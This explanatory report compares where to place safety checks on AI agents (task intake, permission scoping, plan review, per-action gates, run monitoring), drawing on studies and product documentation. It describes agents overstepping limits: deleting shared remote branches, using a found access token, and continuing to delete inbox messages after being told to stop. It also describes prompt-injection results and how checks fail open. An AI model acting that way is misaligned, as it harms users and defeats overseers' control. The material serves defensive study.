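# Where to place safety review of AI agents: at task intake, at the plan, or at each action

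## The stages of an agent's run and the errors a check can make

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It pursues a task by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading the results. Companies now offer agents that write software, handle customer requests and operate ordinary desktop programs. Because agents act, their errors can do more harm than a chatbot's. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mistake that would once have stayed in the text of a conversation can now wipe a file or expose a password. Developers therefore add safety checks, which can come before the agent starts work, after it has written a plan, before each action, or over the whole run. These placements differ a good deal in what they catch and the resources they require.

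### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user types a request, and the program around the model sends it to the model with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the call, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no further tool calls. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

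Each tool call is an *action*, and the whole sequence from the task to the closing message is a *run* (research papers usually write "trajectory" or "trace"). Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the manual for the company's agent software, gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The agent takes five actions: it runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again. It then reports that all three pass. The edit depended on what was in the files, so someone who had only the request could only have guessed what it would be.

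The loop doesn't require a plan, but some products add one. Codex gives its model a tool for recording and updating a task plan, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which the agent explores and proposes changes without editing the source files. Plan review is possible only where the product or the user makes the agent write down its steps, and the agent can still depart from them.

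### Four review points and some deleted branches

A review point is a stage of the run at which a person, a model or a fixed rule can allow, block or question what comes next. A run has four main review points, and a reviewer at a later one generally has more information but can prevent less.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, in which a user tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". In git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, a branch is a separate line of work. Developers keep local branches on their own machines and share remote branches with their team on a server. The agent lists the remote branches, builds a pattern that matches the ones it takes to be old, and issues a command to delete them.

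*StepGuard* (2026), a paper on training models to guard agents, has notation that helps describe the information each reviewer has. The user's request is *u*, the available tools are *T*, the history of earlier actions and their results is *H*, and the next proposed action is *a*.

Intake screening happens before the agent starts, when the reviewer has only the four-word request *u* and *T*, the list of what the agent could do. Any harm can still be prevented at this stage. But the request is ordinary housekeeping, and a reviewer strict enough to refuse it would also refuse a lot of honest work. It is probably more useful to examine *T* and ask whether an agent that tidies branches needs permission to delete things on a shared server. Chen and colleagues distinguish the place where a failure becomes visible from the place where its enabling condition was introduced. Here, the failure becomes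 visible at the delete command, but the permission granted at the start made that command possible.

At plan review, the reviewer also sees the agent's stated steps and whatever the agent read while working them out, and no harm has been done yet. How useful the review is depends on how specific the plan is. A reviewer can easily object to "delete stale branches on the shared server", but learns almost nothing beyond the original request from "find old branches, then remove them".

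Per-action review works with *u*, *T*, *H* and *a*, so the reviewer has the actual command and can tell that it targets the server. Anthropic's reasons for blocking it are that the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. Only the vagueness was apparent at intake. When a check denies a call, the agent receives a rejection message in place of the result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A denial does not undo earlier actions, but here the agent had only read a list, so blocking the deletion prevents all of the damage.

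The same division between plan and action appears in robotics. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) sorts safety checks for embodied agents partly by when they intervene. Checks on the plan assess the consequences of the whole plan before the agent acts. Checks on each low-level action have the richest context, but they must keep pace with the agent.

A per-action review cannot take the agent's later actions into account. *DreamGuard* (2026), which describes a runtime check for agents, separates immediate hazards from long-horizon ones, where an action looks benign by itself but contributes to a bad outcome as effects accumulate over the run. Deleting the branches is an immediate hazard, while listing them was harmless and would have stayed harmless if the agent had stopped to ask.

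Whole-run monitoring covers the accumulated sequence, either during the run or after it ends. A reviewer who reads the finished run can see the request, the list, the pattern, the deletion, the server's reply and the agent's summary, but the branches are already gone. The reviewer can try to restore them from a colleague's copy and revoke the permission. Monitoring during the run is better because it can stop the agent's next action. Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, which documents where users can attach their own checks to Claude Code, states that a check that runs after a tool call cannot block it, because the tool has already run, but a check after a batch of calls can stop the loop before the model's next step.

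*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) takes a position in between. Its system lets the agent work but holds back the final reply while a guard model judges it together with all the actions and results behind it. The guard then releases or replaces the reply. One reason for this design was that checking every tool call would add substantial overhead. The design seems sensible for an agent whose only dangerous output is its answer, but it would not have saved the branches, because the guard judges actions only after the agent has taken them.

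### Who checks, and whether the agent waits

Arguments about placement often assume answers to two other questions. One is who or what does the checking. Review of each action does not require a person, though people tend to picture one. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting in Codex that sends approval requests to a second agent. The requests arise at the edge of the sandbox, the technical boundary that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. The setting changes neither the boundary nor which requests need approval, and OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Claude Code's hooks also allow different kinds of reviewer. A user can set up a short script, a question to a language model or a subagent to run before a tool call. These have very different abilities. The manual's sample script, for example, checks only for one particular file-deletion command,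 so it does not help with branches.

The other choice is whether the agent waits for the check's verdict. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes running an intake check either before the agent starts or alongside it. The company recommends waiting when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and running the check in parallel when speed matters more than avoiding some wasted work. A parallel intake check judges the task, but its verdict may arrive after the agent's first actions. Verdicts can also be finer than yes or no. *DreamGuard* has "pass", "block" and a middle option, "hold", which interrupts the agent when the evidence is weak or when risk has accumulated over earlier steps.

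A check meant to block unsafe actions may let them through when the check itself fails. On most events, if a Claude Code hook crashes or times out, the action goes ahead unless someone has configured the hook to block on failure, so a mistyped file path can disable the check. By contrast, OpenAI recommends that systems for cybersecurity work refuse by default when the review is late or unavailable. It also warns that its input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and its output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. For work that passes through several agents, it recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

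### Where the harm comes from

A malicious user asks the agent for something harmful. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a file, to redirect it from the user's task. An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user authorised, for instance by using a password it found. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges the facts, for instance by taking a shared database for a test copy. Anthropic's threat model for Claude Code covers the last three of these, along with misaligned models that pursue goals of their own.

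The source of harm matters for placement because each source enters the run at a different time. A malicious request is visible at intake if the user states it openly. Injected text usually arrives in the result of an action, after the intake review and often the plan review have finished. Overeagerness and mistakes arise as the agent chooses what to do.

Deleting the branches was overeager if the agent recognised that they were shared and judged that deleting them would help, but a mistake if it took them for the user's own. The command is the same in both cases, and the immediate remedy is to block it. The difference matters more to whoever reads the run afterwards and has to decide what to fix.

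### False positives, misses and base rates

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, which makes the base rate of harm 2%. A check stops 18 of the 20 harmful actions and lets 2 through, so its miss rate is 10% (many papers call this the false negative rate). It also stops 49 of the 980 harmless actions, a false positive rate of 5%. Of the 67 actions the check stops, 18, or about 27%, are harmful.

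If harm is ten times rarer, at 2 actions in 1,000, the same check will on average stop just under two harmful actions and about fifty harmless ones. A person who investigates every alarm will then find real harm about once in 29 tries, even though the check's error rates haven't changed. Judging whether a check is worth having therefore requires some idea of the base rate as well as the two error rates. Developers often measure those error rates on separate collections of actions, which don't reveal the base rate. Anthropic, for example, measured false positives on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its staff and misses on 52 overeager actions selected from real sessions.

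The error rates also measure different items at different review points. At intake the item is a task, and a false positive blocks the user's whole job. Before an action the item is one command, and a false positive may only force a retry, but the check can err several hundred times in a run of several hundred actions. When the item is a whole run, the timing of an alarm also matters. *DreamGuard* marks the first step whose action would cause concrete harm if it ran. An alarm after that step can be correct and still prevent none of the harm from that step.

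Deciding which items are harmful is harder than the arithmetic makes it look. *StepGuard* distinguishes the presence of a risk from an unsafe outcome. If the agent reads a page with hidden instructions and handles them correctly, the run is safe, and a check that marks it unsafe has produced a false positive. In the branch example, blocking the deletion was a false positive if the user meant to include the remote branches and a correct catch otherwise, but the user's four-word request doesn't make clear which they intended.

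### What developers do in practice

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026), the Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu asked developers where they put their effort when overseeing agents. They interviewed 17 people for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They recruited through professional contacts and referrals, and accepted only people who used agents for work at least weekly; 12 of the 17 did so daily. They coded the transcripts in three rounds, starting with participants' own phrases and working up to broader themes.

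They found four kinds of oversight work. *A priori control* means setting limits before handing over a task, with instruction files, autonomy settings, and lists of things the agent must never delete. *Co-planning* means drafting the plan with the agent and splitting the task into small, easily tested pieces. *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent's logs and stepping in. *Post hoc review* means checking and correcting the output afterwards.

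These do not exactly match the four review points. A developer writes a deny list in advance, but the software applies it at each action. Post hoc review in this study mostly meant reading the changed code or the test results, which is a good way to find bad code, but a comparison of changed files would not show that a branch was missing from the server.

Participants talked most about post hoc review. They rarely monitored in real time, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because participants had already divided their work into small tasks, so each run was short and simple. One participant gave another reason to put in effort early. He finds that an agent that has gone off course does not recover when corrected, so he stops it, rewrites the prompt and starts again. Late review also adds work, because the developer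 feels obliged to reread all the code after every fix.

This is good evidence that such habits exist but weak evidence of how common they are. Twelve of the participants worked at Microsoft, where the price of running agents hardly mattered to them. The interviewers also asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the sequence of stages partly reflects the questions, as the researchers acknowledge. The tasks were also small, and developers who hand over a day's work at a time may find monitoring harder to skip.

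The study's most useful finding may be the shortcuts people took in post hoc review. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. Some skimmed, and some trusted the agent when it worked in a language or library they did not know. Five participants treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, so they checked the plan instead of reading much of the code. The study did not test whether the agents had followed their plans.

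## The case for screening the task before work begins

Screening a task at intake requires only one decision, so there is one chance of error, while checking every action may create hundreds. A person can also spend ten minutes deciding whether to give an agent a day's work, but couldn't spend that long on each shell command.

A reviewer at task intake decides before the agent has read anything, so a prompt injection will not normally reach the reviewer. The reviewer can also withhold permissions. An agent that never received the password to the payroll database can't use it to leak payroll data, whether someone tricked the agent or it made a bad choice on its own. This works even if nobody notices the attempt, whereas a later check has to recognise a harmful action when the agent proposes it.

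Developers screen tasks before work begins to refuse some requests, vet the people who make them, and limit each task's permissions. Limiting permissions is the strongest of these, mainly because it doesn't require anyone to guess the user's intentions.

### Refusing the request

Developers train the models that drive agents to refuse clearly malicious tasks. Some also run a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that scores each request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company uses one with Claude Fable 5, a model that it thinks could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules that separates permitted biology from restricted biology, and train the classifier on data based on it. When the classifier flags a request, the system passes it to Opus 5, a model with less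 biological skill. A user whose request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, which is less disruptive than a refusal.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. The company expected many false positives and accepted them, because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on a more detailed constitution, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests were sent to a weaker model. The classifier still has a deliberate safety margin, so it blocks some requests that are very probably benign. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to go to the weaker model.

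A classifier may raise fewer alarms because its owner has narrowed what it covers, rather than because it has become more accurate. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, across all topics. For the next version, *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session. Part of that drop came because Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities.

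Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the best error rates for a production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their system guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Throughout December 2025, the researchers ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. Almost all traffic is harmless, so the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the compute used.

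The system's miss rate is harder to determine. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours to get detailed weapons answers out of the guarded model, and found one serious weakness. That result is impressive, but it doesn't show how often the system misses harmful requests from real users, because the testers were deliberately looking for weaknesses and their attempts weren't a sample of those requests.

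The system judges the prompt at intake, but it also keeps judging while the model writes its reply. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against an older design, which checked the prompt and the reply separately, and 2 in 226,000 against a joint check. Two is a small number to base a comparison on, and the designs guarded different models. But Cunningham and colleagues had good reason to expect a difference, because some harmful requests become recognisable only once the model starts to answer. The problem is presumably worse for agents, whose "answer" may be several hours of work.

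The most recent figures come from a later check. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess each conversation right after replying. Even with the reply available, at a 1% false positive rate it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier presumably misses some too. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new Fable 5 classifier blocks over 99% of cases, but only for one known technique. None of these figures is a miss rate for requests judged before the model has done anything.

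### Vetting the user

Some requests are harmful from one person and useful from another, and no classifier can separate them by their wording. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can't make without growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Security work has the same problem, since a company testing its own network and a criminal trying to break in ask for similar help.

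Vetting deals with this by establishing who the user is. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI is shifting from restricting what models do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Approved defenders get fewer classifier refusals when they analyse malware, look for vulnerabilities or check patches, but OpenAI still blocks them from stealing credentials, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems.

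Anthropic makes a similar division between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1 to vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, at first only in certain US organisations.

One vetting decision covers all of a user's later tasks, so vetting takes very little effort per task. Vetting errors are hard to count, because a criminal who gets through looks like any other customer until someone discovers the misuse. Vetting also attaches trust to an account, which someone can steal. OpenAI requires approved defenders to use phishing-resistant account security, presumably for this reason.

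Vetting users protects only against malicious ones. An honest security engineer's agent can still read a poisoned web page or delete the wrong branch. Vetting may even make those failures more harmful, because a vetted user's agent has more dangerous abilities that an injected instruction could misdirect.

### Granting only the permissions a task needs

The principle of least privilege in computer security is that a person or program should have only the access the job requires. Companies mostly apply this old principle by role, so everyone in finance gets the finance permissions, because setting up an employee's access for every task would take too much time. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that agents remove this obstacle. An agent's task arrives as text, from which a small model can predict the necessary permissions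 almost immediately.

Noyan tested the idea on 600 synthetic tasks for an invented company with six departments. The tasks draw on 15 permissions, such as reading a database or emailing people outside the company, and each permission has a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. An agent with all 15 has an exposure of 31 points. Noyan trained a task classifier, a language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. On those 100, limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the exposure, and adding the classifier raised that to 84.4%.

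The classifier alone removed 84.2% of permissions. The role limits added only 0.2 points, which came from two tasks where they removed a permission the task needed. The measure counts every permission removed, needed or not, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%.

For that reason, the exposure figure means little without a measure of usefulness. Before running the experiments, Noyan required that fewer than 10% of tasks lose a permission they needed, and that precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that the tasks required, reach 0.90. At the recommended setting, precision was 0.915, but 21% of tasks lost at least one needed permission, more than twice the limit. With only 100 test tasks, the 21% is uncertain by about eight points either way, but even the low end of that range is above 10%.

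No other setting met both conditions. The strictest threshold raised precision to 0.941 but denied 27% of tasks something they needed. The loosest denied 16% but lowered precision to 0.832. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan gave six worked examples, denied fewer still, 11% at its standard setting, but its precision was 0.842.

The limit is hard to meet partly because a task needs all its permissions at once. If a task needs three permissions and a classifier grants each one 93% of the time, the task gets all three only about 80% of the time. Noyan's classifier also spread its mistakes almost evenly over twelve permissions, so fixing any single permission would not have solved the problem. A fixed list of rules for external email lowered the figure only to 18%. In use, each affected task would either fail or stop to ask the user for more access.

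With the classifier alone, agents kept an average of about 4.9 of the 31 exposure points, and only about 0.5 of those came from permissions the task didn't need. A better classifier could therefore deny fewer needed permissions, but it could hardly reduce exposure much further. All the tasks were synthetic and legitimate, so the 84.4% measures access removed, and the share of real attacks stopped could be quite different.

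### Rules that users write in advance

Users can also set limits themselves by writing standing rules before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's requests and 7 were overreach, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or reading recent bank transactions.

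One group approved or denied each action. In another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The remaining participants wrote a rule beforehand ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

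The participants mostly hadn't decided in advance, so this is weak evidence against doing so. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which sends each action back to the user when the agent proposes it. The table shows what happened to the group's 245 overreach actions, seven for each of its 35 members.

| Rule | Rules written | Overreach actions covered | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
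| Ask | 114 | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 16 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 140 | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Users approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. Where they had chosen "allow" or "never" in advance, the rules blocked 31 of 46 overreach actions (67%), compared with 33% under "ask". This comparison is imperfect because the people who chose "never" may have been more cautious. Their rules also blocked 11 actions that the users' requests required. The study is better evidence about weak approval during the run than about firm limits set beforehand.

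Oddly, participants with rules approved 67% of the overreach put to them, while those asked about every action approved only 40%. Yan's design can't show why, because participants with rules saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask". Approval fatigue seems unlikely, since they saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 against 18. The automated reviewer doesn't explain much either. It referred all seven overreach actions to the user, so a person made the final decision there too.

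The simulation had no real money or data at stake, which may have made people more relaxed. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the original random assignment, though the results were similar without them.

Every private-data action in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of them without blocking any legitimate action, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known what cases would come up, which may be why people avoid firm rules. Deciding whether an assistant may read someone's bank records is much easier for one task, such as booking a ride to the airport, than for all future tasks. This is an argument for setting permissions task by task, as Noyan's classifier does.

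### When a harmless task turns harmful

The main objection to intake screening is that much of the harm enters later, through injected text or, as with the deleted branches, the agent's own choices. (A reviewer who judges one task at a time may also miss a harmful goal that someone has divided among several innocent-looking tasks.)

This objection is right about request classifiers and vetting, but permissions are different because they hold for the whole run. If the agent in the branch example had been able to delete local branches but not those on the server, its command would have failed. An agent that summarises documents but has no way to send anything out can't leak them, whatever instructions they contain.

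But narrow permissions can't stop harm that uses the access a task needs, and Noyan's figures suggest that most of the access left after scoping is of this kind. A finance agent that has to read the accounts and email an outside auditor can also send the accounts to the wrong person. Noyan proposes finer permissions, such as separate ones for sensitive and ordinary data, which would probably help more than a better classifier. Finer permissions would also give the classifier more to predict, though, and the right recipient or file may depend on something the agent hasn't read yet.

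Noyan also tried banning dangerous combinations of permissions, such as database access together with web requests. While the classifier worked, these bans were never triggered. Without the classifier, when applied to whole departments' permissions, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both of the banned permissions. Noyan concludes that such bans should take effect when the agent tries to use the second permission. That seems right, but it moves the check from intake to the action, and Noyan has not tested it.

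Hostile content can also be present at intake. A user may paste a stranger's email into the request, or a company may turn customer messages into tasks automatically. Noyan accepts that the classifier will grant too much if someone has tampered with the task description. The role limits would still apply, but they leave 72% of the exposure in place.

Some tasks lack a permission they need. If the agent asks for it during the run, the user is in the same position as Yan's participants under an "ask" rule, who approved two thirds of the overreach they saw. A classifier that denies too many permissions at intake may therefore lose some of its protection when users approve requests later.

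### Written rules and enforced gates

Narrow permissions limit damage only if something enforces them. Many people instead write the limits into the agent's instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, set out to compare a one-page rules file with an enforced gate. The gate was a filter between the agent and a mock online service that used no AI model and rejected any request on a fixed list. Three coding agents worked on small programs where taking a shortcut or following a planted instruction meant breaking a rule. In one set of tasks, for example, the agent's own access token did not work, and a more powerful one was in a file that the task did not require. Dhuri switched off the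 agents' built-in permission prompts.

With the gate in place, agents made forbidden requests in 5 of 90 runs (three without the rules file and two with it), and the gate blocked them all. In another 45 runs, Dhuri removed the gate and replaced the rules with neutral text. The same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of those runs, though the service refused them in 3.

Because of an error in the script that ran the experiment, every run with the rules file at these boundaries also had the gate. The results therefore don't answer the main question, which is how often an agent with only the file would have got through. Fifteen runs per condition at each boundary would have been too few to settle it anyway. The file may have had some influence. In all five runs without it, one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, used an access token it had found. In five runs with the file, the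 agent tried to use a found token only once, and the gate stopped it.

The found token also weakens the argument for withholding credentials. Withholding a password protects very little if the agent can read a copy in a file, so whoever sets the permissions also has to search the workspace for copies.

Agents can also read the same rule differently. One line in Dhuri's file required protection against carrying out the same request twice, with payments as an example. Codex added this protection to parts of programs where the task hadn't asked for it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The scores of three other agents given the same file changed by less than 2.5 points. A better writer might have avoided the ambiguity in that line, but instructions for agents will often be ambiguous.

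A written rule can influence an agent but doesn't bind it. Binding an agent takes something outside the model, such as a missing credential, a sandbox or a filter. These controls also have errors. Dhuri's gate worked because the forbidden requests could be listed in advance. A rule in ordinary language, such as "never delete anything", first has to be translated into specific tools to block. Yan built a model-based translator and used it to simulate "never" rules. It failed to stop 14% of the forbidden tools and stopped 4% of the permitted ones. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised the share of permitted tools it interrupted to 7%.

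A gate like Dhuri's uses a list written before the run, but it still has to check every request the agent makes. Each check is fast because it is only a lookup, and nothing the agent reads during the run can change the list.

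## The case for reviewing the plan before it is carried out

A finance agent that has to read the accounts and email an auditor needs permission for both, so narrow permissions can't stop it from sending the accounts to the wrong person. Plan review might prevent this. If step two is "export the full ledger" and step five is "send the export to the address in the supplier's email", a reviewer who reads the two together can see the problem, although neither step looks odd by itself. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, 2026) argues more generally that security is a property of the whole execution a plan creates, so it can't be judged from any single step.

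The reviewer also sees this before the agent has exported anything. As with intake screening, there is only one judgment to make, so a person can take some time over it.

A useful plan has to be specific, but an agent that is supposed to clean up old branches can't name them until it has listed them. If it lists them before planning, the reviewer gets exact names, but instructions hidden in whatever the agent reads can influence the plan. If it plans first, hidden instructions can't influence the plan, but the agent has to guess what it will find.

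### A person approves a written plan

Claude Code's plan mode lets the agent read files and run shell commands before it proposes a plan. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the software in most sessions blocks edits to the source until the user approves the plan. The user can edit the plan, or choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change. The exploratory commands are also actions, so they need their own check. Depending on the settings, either a classifier reviews them or the software prompts the user about any command outside a built-in read-only set.

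Chen and colleagues list plan preview among five practical ways for people to oversee a running agent. Another is step confirmation, which they recommend when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. One reason to want both is that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a command, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. For example, a user may approve the plan "Delete the stale branches" because it is what they want, but the agent may later write a pattern that matches the wrong branches.

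Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely.

That may be true, but the two rates don't prove it. A plan covers many actions, so it contains more to object to. Suppose users have a 3% chance of objecting to each action, independently of the others, and reject any plan that contains an action they object to. They would reject about 39% of 16-action plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39) without examining any action more carefully than they do now.

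Anthropic also does not break down plan rejections by reason. A user might reject a plan because it uses the wrong library, leaves out tests or is too vague, and "No, keep planning" is the usual way to ask for another draft. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues drafted plans with their agents largely to clarify requirements and avoid misunderstandings, which suggests that many rejections are about correctness. People probably also save plan mode for larger or less certain jobs. Most permission requests, by contrast, are for routine commands that should be approved, and a 3% rejection rate would be about right if 3% of them were objectionable.

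Neither figure measures how much harm users prevented. Anthropic's controlled trial of human approvers did measure this, but only for single commands. A comparable trial for plans would insert a harmful step into some of them and count how many people stopped it. Without one, the 39% mainly shows that people engage with plans enough to ask for changes, which is still encouraging because a reviewer who approves everything can't catch harmful steps.

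### A second model criticises the plan

A model can review every plan without the lapses in attention that affect human reviewers, but the evidence on existing plan critics is discouraging. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several guard models against prompt injections and found that they missed about 41% of the attacks on average. Even when a guard noticed the risk, the system blocked the attack in fewer than 38% of cases, and the agent completed the user's legitimate task in fewer than 3%.

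One of the critics was Safiron, which Huang and colleagues trained in 2025 to flag risky plans and explain the risk. Without a guard, an agent running on the model Qwen3-32B carried out 99% of the attacks hidden in its tool results. With Safiron's feedback, it still carried out 61% and completed only 8% of the users' tasks. Sun and colleagues tested Safiron in their own framework, alongside a guard they had built for that framework, so the comparison may be a little unfair to Safiron. The gap is still large enough to suggest that flagging a risky plan and getting the agent to produce a better one are different skills.

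### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

Some designers have the agent plan the whole task before it reads any data, so that nothing it reads can change the plan. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It uses two language models. The first sees only the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes the whole task as a short program. If the user wants a summary of meeting notes sent to a colleague, the program finds the notes, passes them to the second model to summarise, and sends the summary to the colleague. The second model reads the notes but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can enforce rules about who may receive it.

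An instruction hidden in the notes might corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. If the program has branches, data that the agent reads can determine which one runs but can't create a new one.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger loss of performance on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which a lead agent delegates work to four specialists. Applying CaMeL to every agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

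Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result shows it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can take that step only if the planner foresaw it. In some runs, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a nearby machine or date instead. The lead agent's program used the substitute because it had no step for checking what the specialist returned.

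On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks per model, CaMeL cut the average success rate of injections from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the reduction came from two older models. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. An extended version, which keeps data separate from instructions when one agent hands work to another, brought the rate to zero for every model, but it lowered the completion rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points.

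In these tests, the strongest models lost 13 points of task completion with almost no measured gain in security. The results probably understate the design's value, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that large-scale testing with adaptive attackers has found successful attacks on every frontier model it covered. A structural guarantee is most useful against an attacker who keeps trying, and for work predictable enough to plan entirely in advance, such as a monthly payment run.

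Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are a harder case, because the planner can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes one large program with a branch for whatever the agent might encounter, such as a cookie banner. A separate model identifies which condition holds on the screen, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of the steps in a program were fallbacks that never ran.

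The system kept "up to 57%" of a frontier model's performance. This figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts worked, which happened on 62 of 109 tasks. Judging by the totals, these 109 are the tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had solved. On the first attempt, the system solved 31 of them, or 28%. Repeated attempts are harmless in a test environment, but in real work a second attempt might send a second email. The system also used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the unprotected agent. Misleading content on the screen could still steer the protected agent into the wrong branch.

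A plan can be harmful even if it is fixed before execution. If it includes deleting the shared branches, the interpreter will delete them. Someone still has to review the plan, and Foerster and colleagues point out that a complete plan makes this possible. But the plan for changing a font size can run to 213 lines of code with 40 branches, and few people will read that much before approving it.

Nikolaou gives this job to software. CaMeLoT converts a CaMeL plan into a map of every state the run could reach. A model checker, a program that searches such maps exhaustively, then tests the map against rules about the order of events. A rule might forbid the agent from contacting an outside address after reading a private file. If any path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the agent can repair the plan before it calls any tool. This is probably the purest case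 for plan review, because the checker examines how steps combine across every branch. But somebody has to write the rules, and no general rule could determine whether a user who said "clean up old branches" meant the ones on the server.

### Reviewing each next step with TRIAD

In TRIAD, which Sun and colleagues released in June 2026, before each action the agent writes a short plan for its next move and proposes a tool call. A guard model with 9 billion parameters reads both, along with the user's task, the history and the list of tools. It then writes feedback and gives one of three verdicts.

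If the guard returns "proceed", the call runs. If it returns "refuse", the agent declines the task and the run ends. If it returns "update", the agent receives the feedback and writes a new plan, which the guard checks again. The run stops if the guard hasn't accepted a plan after three rounds of revision.

The "update" verdict exists because a task containing a prompt injection is only partly harmful. The user's request is still legitimate, but a guard that can only allow or block must block that request to stop the attack. To teach the guard the difference, Sun and colleagues collected 5,288 agent runs and had GPT-5.4 write feedback for them. They assigned "update" to runs that an injection had compromised and "refuse" to runs that began with a harmful request.

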